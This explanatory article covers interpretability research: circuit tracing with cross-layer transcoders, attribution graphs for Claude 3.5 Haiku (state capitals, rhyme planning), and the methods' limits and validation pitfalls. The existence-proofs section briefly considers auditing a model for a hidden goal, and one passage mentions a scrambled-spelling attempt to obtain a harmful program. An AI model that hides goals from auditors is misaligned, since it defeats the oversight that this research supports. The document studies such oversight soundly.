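In March 2025 Anthropic's interpretability team published *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which describes a method for tracing how a model's parts work together to produce an answer, one prompt at a time. Lindsey and colleagues used the method to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers build an approximate copy of the model out of readable features and draw a diagram of how the copy produces its answer. They then experiment on the original model to check whether the diagram describes it too.

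### Replacing the MLP layers with features

A transcoder is a second network that learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from the same input, with only a few features active at a time. A sparse autoencoder only re-expresses the activations at one point in the model, and doesn't show how the model computes the next step from them.

Anthropic trained a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and at every later one. If xₗ is the residual stream at layer l, the encoder calculates how active that layer's features are:

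aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ xₗ).

Eₗ is a table of weights that the transcoder learns. JumpReLU leaves a number alone if it is above a threshold and otherwise turns it into zero. The decoder then estimates the MLP's output by adding up what the features in this layer and all earlier layers contribute:

ŷₗ = D(1,l) a₁ + D(2,l) a₂ + … + D(l,l) aₗ.

D(1,l) holds what the features of layer 1 write to layer l, D(2,l) what those of layer 2 write, and so on. Training minimises

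Σₗ ‖yₗ − ŷₗ‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖dᵢ‖ · aᵢ).

The first part measures how far the estimates are from the real MLP outputs yₗ, over all layers. The second part penalises active features. Here dᵢ stands for everything that feature i writes to any layer, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and c sets how soon it levels off. The function tanh starts at 0 and flattens out near 1, so a very strong feature is penalised hardly more than a moderately strong one. The penalty therefore works roughly like a count of the active features.

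The team trained such transcoders for a small 18-layer research model, with up to 10 million features, and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with up to 30 million. Very few features are active at once. The largest versions averaged 88 active features per token for the small model and 235 for Haiku.

Letting features write to many layers makes the diagrams shorter. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model the puzzle "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", whose answer is Denmark. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the diagram contained a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features activating one another. The cross-layer version collapsed this chain into features at the first layer. But the separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which is missing from the shorter diagram. If this reinforcement happens in the original model, the shorter, more readable diagram is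 less accurate.

Once the transcoder is ready, the researchers can replace all the MLP layers with its features. They call the result a replacement model. The largest one for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on about 50% of a varied set of prompts. The researchers kept only prompts where the original's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80%, so this was a harder test than ordinary text. Errors also build up, because each layer of the replacement model works on the slightly wrong output of the layers before it.

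Newer replacement models can agree with the original much more often. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the replacement model for a 0.6-billion-parameter network gave the same top token as the original 98.7% of the time. The study used its own small set of prompts, so the two figures do not show how much the method has improved. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) also warns against confusing how well a transcoder imitates each MLP layer with how well the whole replacement model behaves like the original. The second matters more for explaining a model, because the replacement should account for the behaviour on its own and react to a disturbance as the original does.

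### Drawing the graph for one prompt

Because the copy gives a different answer from the original half the time, the researchers correct it for each prompt they study. They measure the difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLP's output at every layer and position, and add it back in as an "error node". They also record which earlier words each attention head drew information from in the original model, and hold those attention patterns fixed, along with the numbers the model uses to rescale the residual stream. Ameisen and colleagues call this corrected copy the local replacement model.

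On that prompt, the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original. This is no evidence that the explanation is right, since the researchers have simply added in whatever was missing. The benefit is that the input to each feature is now a plain sum, and they can calculate how much each source adds to it. The contribution of a source feature s to a target feature t, which becomes an arrow or "edge" in the attribution graph, is

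A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t),

the activation of the source times the weight between the two features. The weight depends on how well the direction that the source writes matches the direction that the target reads.

In an invented example, the residual stream has only two numbers. A "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4. For each unit of activation, it writes (1, 0.5) at one layer and (0.5, 0) at the next, for a total of (1.5, 0.5). A "Texas" feature at a later layer reads the stream with weights (0.4, 0.4). The weight between the two features is 1.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, so the edge is 4 × 0.8 = 3.2.

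The Texas feature has other inputs too. Suppose that a "state" feature adds 0.6, a "Europe" feature subtracts 0.5 and the error nodes add 0.7. With the 3.2 from the Dallas feature, the sum is 3.2 + 0.6 − 0.5 + 0.7 = 4.0. If the threshold is 1.5, the sum exceeds it and the Texas feature has an activation of 4.0. Without the Dallas feature, the sum would be only 0.8 and the Texas feature would be inactive. Researchers can test this prediction. They can't interpret the 0.7 from the error nodes.

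When the two features are at different words, the weight also includes what the attention heads carry from one word to the other. The graph shows that the information moved, but not why the heads attended where they did.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. The researchers prune it by keeping the nodes and edges that most influence the output, directly or through other nodes. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the behaviour explained by about 20%. Heavier pruning makes the graph simpler but less complete. On one prompt about an acronym, a graph of 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, which measures how much of the important input comes from features still in the graph. The default setting left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, and a graph of 27 nodes scored 0.58.

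Next, the researchers read examples of text that activate each feature, label the features, and group those that play the same role. In a prompt about the invented "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Because the model was working out the acronym, only the word's first letter, D, mattered, so the researchers merged the three into one "supernode". They grouped features by hand because none of the automatic methods they tried worked every time. The simple diagrams in articles about this research therefore include a good deal of human judgement.

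### Testing the graph on the original model

At this point the graph is only a hypothesis about the original model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares the replacement model to a model organism in biology. A result in mice can suggest what to look for in people, but researchers still have to test it in people.

Lindsey and colleagues test the diagram by intervening on a group of features while the original model runs on the same prompt. To inhibit a group, they usually set it to a negative multiple of its normal activation instead of zero. They chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust the diagram to fit the results.

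The intervention technique holds part of the model's activity at chosen values up to a certain layer. Within those layers, the direct effects are bound to match the graph, so that agreement doesn't count as a success. Lindsey and colleagues point this out and treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

An addition problem shows how well such predictions can work and where they fail. When Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates 36 + 59, the graph contains one route that estimates the sum and another that works out its last digit. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" changed the answer from 95 to 98. This fits the graph quite well, since the tens digit stayed the same and 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading too much into such arithmetic.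 The graph correctly separated the two routes but did not predict exactly what would happen when one was disrupted.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, as taught in school. They found no sign of this procedure in the graph, so asking the model was no substitute for tracing the computation.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

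In the best-known example, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". A person would first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. A language model might do the same, or it might go straight from Dallas to Austin because the two appeared together so often in its training data.

In the attribution graph, Lindsey and colleagues found both a two-step route and a shortcut. On the two-step route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated a group that the researchers labelled "say a capital", which makes the names of capitals more likely. The Texas group and the "say a capital" group together activated "say Austin". The shortcut consisted of direct connections from Dallas to Austin.

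The team then inhibited these groups one at a time in the original model. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left the Texas features much the same. Inhibiting "say a capital" led the model to complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

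These results show that the model processes the two parts of the question partly separately. They are weaker evidence that Texas is a real step in the calculation, because damage to a network can spoil an answer in many ways. To test this further, the researchers gave the model the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found the features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento".

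A malfunction would be very unlikely to produce the capital of California. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so the later part of the calculation must have used the state that the researchers had put in. Other swaps worked too, although places that were not US states sometimes needed a stronger intervention. The researchers suggest that such places may fit less naturally into this circuit. The experiment shows that the model looks up a capital for whatever state is active at that step, but not how it stores the fact that Sacramento is the capital of California.

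The result also holds without cross-layer transcoders. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced the Dallas question in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, using the model's own neurons instead of trained features. Their method picked out 257 neurons, from which they chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups that matched the ones in Claude. Changing the activity of any group except the "state" group changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the Texas neurons, the model named the capitals of other states. They also found a single "say a capital" neuron that could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. Two groups of researchers therefore found the same steps in two companies' models using different units of study, which is much better evidence than a second graph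 of the same kind would have been.

### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

Language models produce one token at a time, so Lindsey and colleagues expected them to write poetry by starting a line and looking for a rhyme when they reached the end. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers were surprised to find that much of the important activity in the graph for the word "rabbit" was at the new-line token, the invisible character that ends the first line, before Claude had written any of the second. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for words that would rhyme, including "rabbit" and "habit". These features made "rabbit" more likely at the end of the second line.

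The team also made a graph for the word "like", in the middle of the second line. The same "rabbit" features were active there and promoted features for comparisons such as "like a", so the planned word seemed to influence the words leading up to it as well as the ending. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude rewrote the line to end in "habit".

They then activated either "rabbit" or "green" at the new-line token in a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. One poem began with moonlight, and its second line originally ended in "night". With "green" activated, Claude wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but no longer rhymes. In the carrot poem, the intervention had an effect only at the new-line token.

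This is strong evidence that Claude sometimes chooses a word in advance and writes towards it. It is less clear how often Claude does this. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, Claude may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the planned word.

Later studies suggest that models differ in how far ahead they plan. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if its representation of a future word both causes it to produce that word and shapes the words before it. They found simple cases of this in Alibaba's Qwen-3 models. When the 14-billion-parameter model completes "Someone who handles financial records is", features for "accountant" help it choose "an" instead of "a". On rhyming couplets, however, the models often identified a rhyme early but seldom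 planned far ahead.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show why intervention is needed to test whether a model plans its rhyme at the new-line token. They trained simple classifiers to predict the coming rhyme from a model's activity at that token, and this worked in the largest models of all three families they tested. They then copied in the new-line activity from a poem with a different rhyme. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, this changed the rhyme up to 63% of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it did almost nothing, although copying in the activity at the first line's last word did change the rhyme. These two models had information about the rhyme at the new line but used the information at the rhyming word instead.

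Like Gemma-3-27B, the older open model Gemma2 9B has a plan for the rhyme at the new line. *What's the plan?* (2026) could change the rhyme by intervening at that position in Gemma2 9B, but not in Llama 3.1 8B. The mechanism that Anthropic found in Claude therefore exists in some other models, but a similar ability to rhyme does not guarantee it.

### What the graphs leave out

The Dallas and rhyming cases are successes that Anthropic chose to present, and Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the published cases are a biased sample, partly because the tools show some mechanisms better than others. We therefore can't infer from the success rate of about a quarter of prompts what share of the model's behaviour people could understand in the same way, especially since the researchers also chose which prompts to try.

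One reason for failure is the transcoder's reconstruction error. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest transcoder had a normalised error of about 22%. The graph represents this error as error nodes, which have no inputs, so tracing stops when it reaches one. In one example, someone uses scrambled spelling to ask for a harmful program, and Claude refuses. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what had led to the refusal. The transcoder had seen little text like this in training.

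The frozen attention patterns cause a different problem. Consider a text that mentions visiting Aunt Sally and later continues "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Claude adds "Sally", and the original graph shows that this came from the earlier "Sally". That is true but explains very little, because the graph doesn't show why the model attended to that word. The same problem occurs with multiple-choice questions, where the graph shows the model copying the letter B from the list of options but not how it identified B as the correct answer.

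Graphs also show only active features, but sometimes a feature matters because it has been suppressed. Claude has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default but suppressed by familiar names. To explain why Claude invents an answer, a researcher has to find out why these features were inactive. Ameisen's team did this by comparing prompts about the basketball player Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". This method works if the researcher already suspects which inactive features matter, but the transcoder has millions of others.

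Even a complete graph could be unfaithful. The transcoder learns to reproduce the outputs of the MLP layers, but it may compute them differently. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by disturbing the local replacement model and the original model in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Over more layers the differences grew considerably, and the sizes of the effects could be badly wrong. A separate test compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of actually removing the first feature, and the rankings by these two measures had a correlation of 0.72. A graph is therefore useful for choosing experiments, but a long chain of steps needs testing at intermediate points. Several different circuits may also fit the same results.

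Finally, each graph covers only one prompt. In August 2025 Neuronpedia published a review by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and other researchers, from five organisations in all. It describes the graphs as "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. They can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. Other researchers have found evidence that models arrange numbers along a helix and add them with a kind of trigonometry. The graphs split this process into separate features for particular combinations of digits, which hides the overall pattern.

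Combining many graphs is hard because the features are often too specific. Ameisen's team wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The transcoder had split whatever makes Claude write "during" into many features for different contexts, and larger transcoders split it further.

### Which limits later work has addressed

Anthropic's team dealt with part of the attention problem at the end of July 2025, about four months after the original papers. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the way an attention head decides where to look. The head compares the list of numbers at the current word with the list at each earlier word and gives each earlier word a score. Both lists are sums of features, so the researchers can split the score into one term for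 each pair:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢ kⱼ (uᵢ · M vⱼ) + remaining terms.

Here qᵢ is the strength of a feature at the current word, kⱼ is the strength of a feature at the earlier word, uᵢ and vⱼ are the directions of those features, and M is a table of the head's weights. The remaining terms contain constants and errors. A large term means this pair of features contributed strongly to the head's attention to the earlier word.

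For the Aunt Sally text, the important heads attended to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from "Sally" in these heads, Claude stopped repeating the name and predicted common names for aunts instead. In the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to "correct answer" features on the right option, and moving these features to a wrong option shifted Claude's answer.

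The improvement had drawbacks. To track individual heads, Kamath and colleagues used sparse autoencoders at each layer instead of the cross-layer transcoder, so contributions through the MLP layers were no longer simple sums. The method also does not automatically explain why a head ignored the other words. When the team tried to find out how Claude had recognised 1945 as the correct answer, error nodes again hid part of the computation.

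Access to the method has improved more than anything else. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* lets anyone draw graphs for several open models, share them, and change features to see how the output changes. By the August 2025 review, people had made over 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, and several groups had reproduced many of the original findings, mostly in small models. *CLT-Forge* (2026) added a library for training cross-layer transcoders, which had been one of the most resource-intensive parts of the work.

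Reading the graphs also takes time. With practice, Lindsey and colleagues could usually see the overall picture within one to two hours when the method worked, not counting follow-up experiments. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models instead of people to label and group the features. The study covers only one model and 15 reference graphs, and its grouping ignores where features are in the network and how they affect one another. Automating this work could still make a large difference, because researchers could search many graphs for interesting ones instead of guessing which prompts to study.

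An automatic labeller also needs the right information. In *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner described two "green" features in Claude that looked much alike in the usual examples. Both were active when the researchers asked for the colour of grass. Inhibiting one changed the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect. The second feature was involved in writing colours as computer codes, and inhibiting it changed the answer when the question asked for the code for green. The two features differed in which later features they connected to. Information about these connections helped a language model guess which of several similar features would change an answer, but the model still made many mistakes.

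*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster way to find circuits. The method records a model's activity on many inputs and uses a form of linear regression to work out which parts predict which others. On a set of test circuits with known answers, it was about as accurate as leading methods and took much less computation. It also gives one circuit for a whole task instead of one for each prompt. But it relies only on observation, and two features may rise and fall together because a third drives both, so the circuit still needs testing by intervention. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) compares the shapes of attribution graphs across many questions that a model answers from supplied documents. Correct answers tended to have deeper and better-connected graphs than answers that did not fit the documents,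 and the researchers used this difference to train a detector.

Other groups have applied circuit tracing to new kinds of model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to a version of Gemma that handles both images and text, and *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to image generators, with mixed results. In one generator, edits meant to overcome a habitual colour still destroyed a third of the objects, though edits to features chosen only because they were active together did worse. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) traces only what changed when developers turned an ordinary language model into one that reasons at length, which is a smaller task but leaves the ordinary model unexplained.

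Lindsey and colleagues expected from the start that something better would replace the cross-layer transcoder, though Anthropic's team was still using it in May 2026. Arora and colleagues showed that neurons can serve the same purpose in some cases without any reconstruction error, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* describes many transcoder features as "neurons in disguise". If neurons are enough, researchers may be able to skip training a transcoder, the most resource-intensive step. But Arora's team found that a reasonably full circuit contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

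According to RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a relay of the Anthropic team's news feed, Anthropic published a different method in May 2026 that trains Claude to translate its internal state into ordinary language. Such a translation could be much quicker to read than a graph, but it describes one state without explaining the steps that led to it, and it also needs testing.

### What one traced mechanism shows about "impossible"

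Lindsey and colleagues call their cases existence proofs. Each is evidence that a particular mechanism operates in a particular situation. One such case is enough to refute the strongest form of scepticism, that nobody can understand anything about how a large language model reaches its answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku was a commercial product, and nobody had designed its circuit for state capitals, yet people understood the circuit well enough to change the model's answer to one they had chosen in advance.

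Tracing a hundred mechanisms would not show that researchers can trace them all, particularly if the first hundred were the easiest. Nor would it show that complete understanding is practical. If each graph took two hours to read, a million graphs would take one person about a thousand working years, and a million is a tiny share of the possible prompts. Automation could cut this time enormously, so this estimate does not prove that complete understanding is impossible. But even with faster reading, researchers would still learn about only one prompt at a time unless they could find rules that cover many prompts.

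Existence proofs also do little to show that something is absent. An auditor checking whether Claude has a hidden goal could settle the question by finding the mechanism on one prompt. But if the auditor finds nothing, the mechanism may still be in an error node or an inactive feature, or it may appear only on an untried prompt. Lindsey's team says a failed search with its present methods should reduce suspicion of a dangerous model only very modestly.

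## When experiments give false explanations or several that fit equally well

Nobody knows for certain how Claude 3.5 Haiku works out the capital of Texas, so researchers can't check an attribution graph against the correct explanation. But they can test their methods on a machine that people already understand. If a method gives a wrong account of that machine, it may also give a wrong account of a neural network.

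### A games console studied like a brain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502 chip as neuroscientists study a brain. The chip ran early home computers and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed it under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, and written an exact simulation. Jonas and Kording used the simulation to start up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated the three games as three behaviours of an animal. They could record the activity of any transistor or disable it. They also knew what a good explanation would look like, because engineering students learn it. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then moves or adds numbers held in small stores called registers.

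First they disabled the transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study lesions in a brain. Losing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, losing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games, and losing any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two. If losing a transistor stopped only Donkey Kong, someone who didn't know the chip might call it a "Donkey Kong transistor". That label would be wrong, because the transistor does some simple job, such as helping to add two digits, which Donkey Kong happened to need while starting up and the other games did not. There is little reason to think the label would help with a fourth game.

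Neuroscientists also plot tuning curves, which show how a neuron's firing depends on some property of what the animal sees. Jonas and Kording plotted how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the last pixel on the screen. A few transistors had strong, tidy curves, but none of the five they present has a direct role in setting that pixel's brightness. The curves probably arose because both the picture and the transistors' activity changed with the stage of the game.

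Connectivity analysis was no more helpful. An algorithm sorted the transistors into several "types" by their connections, although the chip has only one physical type. Granger causality tests for influence by checking whether past activity in one region helps predict activity in another. It correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, but in Pitfall it missed that the accumulator also affects the registers.

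Yuri Lazebnik made an earlier version of this complaint about molecular biology in his 2002 essay "Can a biologist fix a radio?". As Jonas and Kording describe it, he imagined biologists shooting metal particles at many identical radios and noting which damaged component went with which fault. To Lazebnik, understanding a radio meant being able to repair a broken one.

Researchers can make the same mistake with language models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that removing the circuit for one task harmed performance on an unrelated task about as much as removing the unrelated task's own circuit. Such a circuit is like the 1,560 transistors that every game needs. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but only a small part of each example's circuit recurred across examples of the same task.

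The chip study is a warning about particular methods, and it doesn't show that the chip can't be understood. Jonas and Kording thought they would have learned more from the lesions if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as one addition. Interpretability researchers can come close to this because they choose the prompts. They can also swap values inside the network, as with Texas and California, instead of only destroying parts.

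### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

An even simpler check is to apply a method to a network with random weights. The network has learned nothing, so any explanation that involves a learned skill is false. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, by Meloux and colleagues, takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose signal seemed to predict emotional situations. A scanner measures many spots at once. If 1,000 of them vary at random and the significance test has a 5% false positive rate, about fifty will look meaningful unless researchers correct for the number of tests.

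Meloux and colleagues ran a version of the dead salmon experiment on a language model. They gave random weights to BERT, an older model from Google, and fed it 300 film reviews. Some measures of its activity correlated with whether the review was positive. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a network's activations, and it predicted whether a review was positive better than chance.

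The correlations are flukes, like those in the dead salmon study, and a standard correction for multiple comparisons removes them. The probe's success is real but easy to misread. A random network scrambles its input without erasing it, so "terrible" and "wonderful" still produce different activations, and a probe can learn to tell them apart. The probe uses information that was already in the text, so its success is no evidence that the network computes whether a review is positive.

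Meloux and colleagues therefore propose comparing the trained network with many randomised copies of it. If there are B copies, the probability of doing this well by luck is estimated as

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

With 20 copies, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

They ran this test with 100 random copies on three kinds of published finding. For film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers passed. The third finding was that the small model Pythia-160M represents where places are on a map. The numbers the model assigns to the words of a place name, before any layer has processed them, already accounted for about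 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers lowered this to about 38%, and the last layers of the trained model did clearly better than the random ones. This finding therefore passed, but the effect was much smaller than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of them. A language model labelled 100 features per autoencoder, then used each label to judge where in a text the feature was active. In the largest model, the scores for these judgements overlapped between the trained and random networks. When the researchers gave each word a new random code every time it appeared, the scores fell almost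 to chance. This suggests that the autoencoders were picking up patterns in the text, which random layers had passed on.

The features themselves did differ. In random networks, they mostly responded to one word or a handful, in late layers as well as early ones. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as we would expect if they represented something more abstract. The study shows that researchers can't use a good average labelling score to distinguish features such as "Texas" from features that merely detect a word, but it doesn't show that features such as "Texas" are illusions. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely running the same measurements on random networks.

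### Two recipes for the same function

A network may also have real structure that several explanations fit equally well. A network that computes XOR ("exclusive or") is a simple example. XOR takes two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1.

One recipe for XOR checks whether at least one of the inputs, A and B, is 1 (OR) and whether they are not both 1 (NAND), then returns 1 if both checks succeed. Another checks whether only A is 1 and whether only B is 1, then returns 1 if either check succeeds.

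| A | B | OR | NAND | OR and NAND | A alone | B alone | A alone or B alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | **1** | 1 | 0 | **1** |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The two recipes always give the same answer, so inputs and outputs alone can't distinguish them, but an intervention can. Suppose both inputs are 0, and we replace the first check's result with the one it would give if both inputs were 1. In the OR/NAND recipe, OR changes from 0 to 1, NAND stays at 1, and the answer becomes 1. In the other recipe, the first check is "A alone", which is 0 whether both inputs are 0 or both are 1, so the answer stays 0.

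The same experiment works on a very small network. Here are two networks that compute XOR, each with two neurons, h₁ and h₂:

Network 1: h₁ = max(0, A + B),  h₂ = max(0, A + B − 1),  output = h₁ − 2h₂.

Network 2: h₁ = max(0, A − B),  h₂ = max(0, B − A),  output = h₁ + h₂.

In network 1, h₁ is above zero when OR is 1, and h₂ is above zero when NAND is 0. If we run it on (0, 0) but copy in the value of h₁ from (1, 1), which is 2, the output changes from 0 to 2. The OR/NAND recipe predicts this change if we count any output above ½ as 1. In network 2, h₁ is 0 on both inputs, so the same experiment changes nothing, as the other recipe predicts. A function can therefore have two equally good recipes while each network that computes it clearly follows one of them.

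### Counting every explanation of a small network

A network is harder to explain when it has more neurons than it needs. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with six hidden neurons, in two layers of three, to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to search exhaustively for explanations that met the field's standards.

They first tested every possible part of the network, or circuit, by deleting the rest and checking whether that part could still compute XOR. They found 85 circuits that did so perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in a circuit as a logical step, such as OR, that fitted its activations. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 valid sets of labels, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

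Then they worked in the other direction, starting with the two recipes above and searching for groups of neurons that could be carrying out the steps. To test a candidate, they swapped in activity from another input and checked whether the output changed as the recipe predicted. They found 159 arrangements that passed every test, including some for each recipe. Both recipes can pass because each is tested only on the neurons assigned to its own steps.

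Some of these explanations differ less than the totals suggest. For example, adding a useless connection to a working circuit gives another working circuit. But keeping only the simplest explanations still left more than one, and the search missed some explanations because it never let several neurons share one label.

The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. As the researchers increased the layer size from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with recipes. These medians leave out networks in which the search found nothing. The search that started with circuits never found exactly one explanation, and the search that started with recipes did so in fewer than 2% of networks. In a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the last few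 layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

But when Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. A network that computes more functions probably has less spare capacity for duplicate routes. Language models do an enormous number of things, so we can't simply extrapolate from toy networks to Claude. The researchers accept that the problem might disappear in large models, but think that anyone who believes this should show why.

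*Dead Salmons* gives an example that explains much of the ambiguity. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two internal neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Deleting either neuron alone leaves the output equal to X. "A does it", "B does it" and "A and B both do it" are therefore all perfect explanations by the usual test for a circuit. Preferring the smallest explanation leaves a tie between the first two, though each omits half of the mechanism.

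Further experiments can separate these explanations. If we set A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, whereas it would output 0 if only B mattered. Doing the same to B rules out the claim that only A matters, which leaves the explanation that includes both. In this case there was a single best explanation, but the usual test was too weak to find it. When an explanation is exactly right, adding experiments can only shrink the list of explanations that fit. In a large network, the difficulty is knowing which experiments to add.

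### When the mapping does the work

Swap experiments are stronger than deletion, but they depend on a mapping, which states what activity in the network corresponds to each step of the proposed algorithm. In the XOR networks, one neuron stood for one step. In a large model, a step may be spread over many neurons, so researchers often train a mapping to find it. The mapping φ reversibly turns a list of activations into a new list of the same length, part of which stands for the step. Researchers replace that part with the corresponding part from another input, convert the list back into activations, and let the network finish. The mapping's score is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

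Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if φ can be any reversible mapping, then under certain assumptions every network perfectly matches every algorithm for its task. The two most important are that each layer keeps enough information to identify the input, and that for every output, each layer has some pattern of activity that would produce it. The others are that the possible inputs can be listed, that the network has room for the algorithm's steps, and that it solves the task.

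If the activations identify the input, an unrestricted mapping can effectively contain a table of every input and swap. For each one, it can look up the answer the algorithm would give and choose activations that make the network give that answer. The score is then perfect, but the agreement comes from the mapping and provides no evidence about how the network works.

The researchers also trained such mappings in practice. They used an algorithm for completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm first determines the order of the names and then uses it to choose one. With a flexible mapping, the algorithm matched Pythia models perfectly, even when the models had random weights and couldn't do the task.

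An obvious reply is to allow only simple mappings. Most researchers already use linear ones, in which a step corresponds to a direction among the activations. For the sentences about names, a linear mapping scored nearly perfectly only after the model was trained, and its score roughly followed the model's own ability. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that no pretrained large language model was known to use a non-linear representation for a step in its computation, although small networks do have such representations. If that holds generally, researchers who use only linear mappings will miss little, but otherwise they will miss part of what the model does.

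The restriction is also weaker than it looks. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) started with a rule that no English speaker follows, in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one ("The woman next to the counter are"). They found a linear mapping under which a one-billion-parameter Pythia model appeared to contain this rule. One direction in the model's activity separated men from women, and an unrelated direction controlled whether the next verb was singular or plural. The mapping combined these directions, so copying over a subject's gender also pushed the verb towards singular or plural.

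Their second example was more believable than that rule and could have fooled people. When we add 27 and 64, we carry a 1 from the ones to the tens. An established benchmark included this as a step that Llama 3.1 8B might use. With the slightly more flexible mapping, the researchers could apparently switch the carrying off, and the model answered 81 instead of 91. They then removed the two dimensions of activity that the mapping relied on. If the model used these to carry, its accuracy at addition should have dropped sharply, but it fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the "carry" was spurious, but not proof, because another part of the model might have compensated.

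The Dallas experiment is less vulnerable to this problem because Anthropic's team used features it already had rather than searching for a mapping that would make the swap succeed. But Sutter and colleagues suspect that a sparse autoencoder could sometimes merge two unrelated directions into one feature. A successful swap is good evidence, and it is stronger when researchers also show that the model depends on the part they changed.

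### Many circuits in real language models

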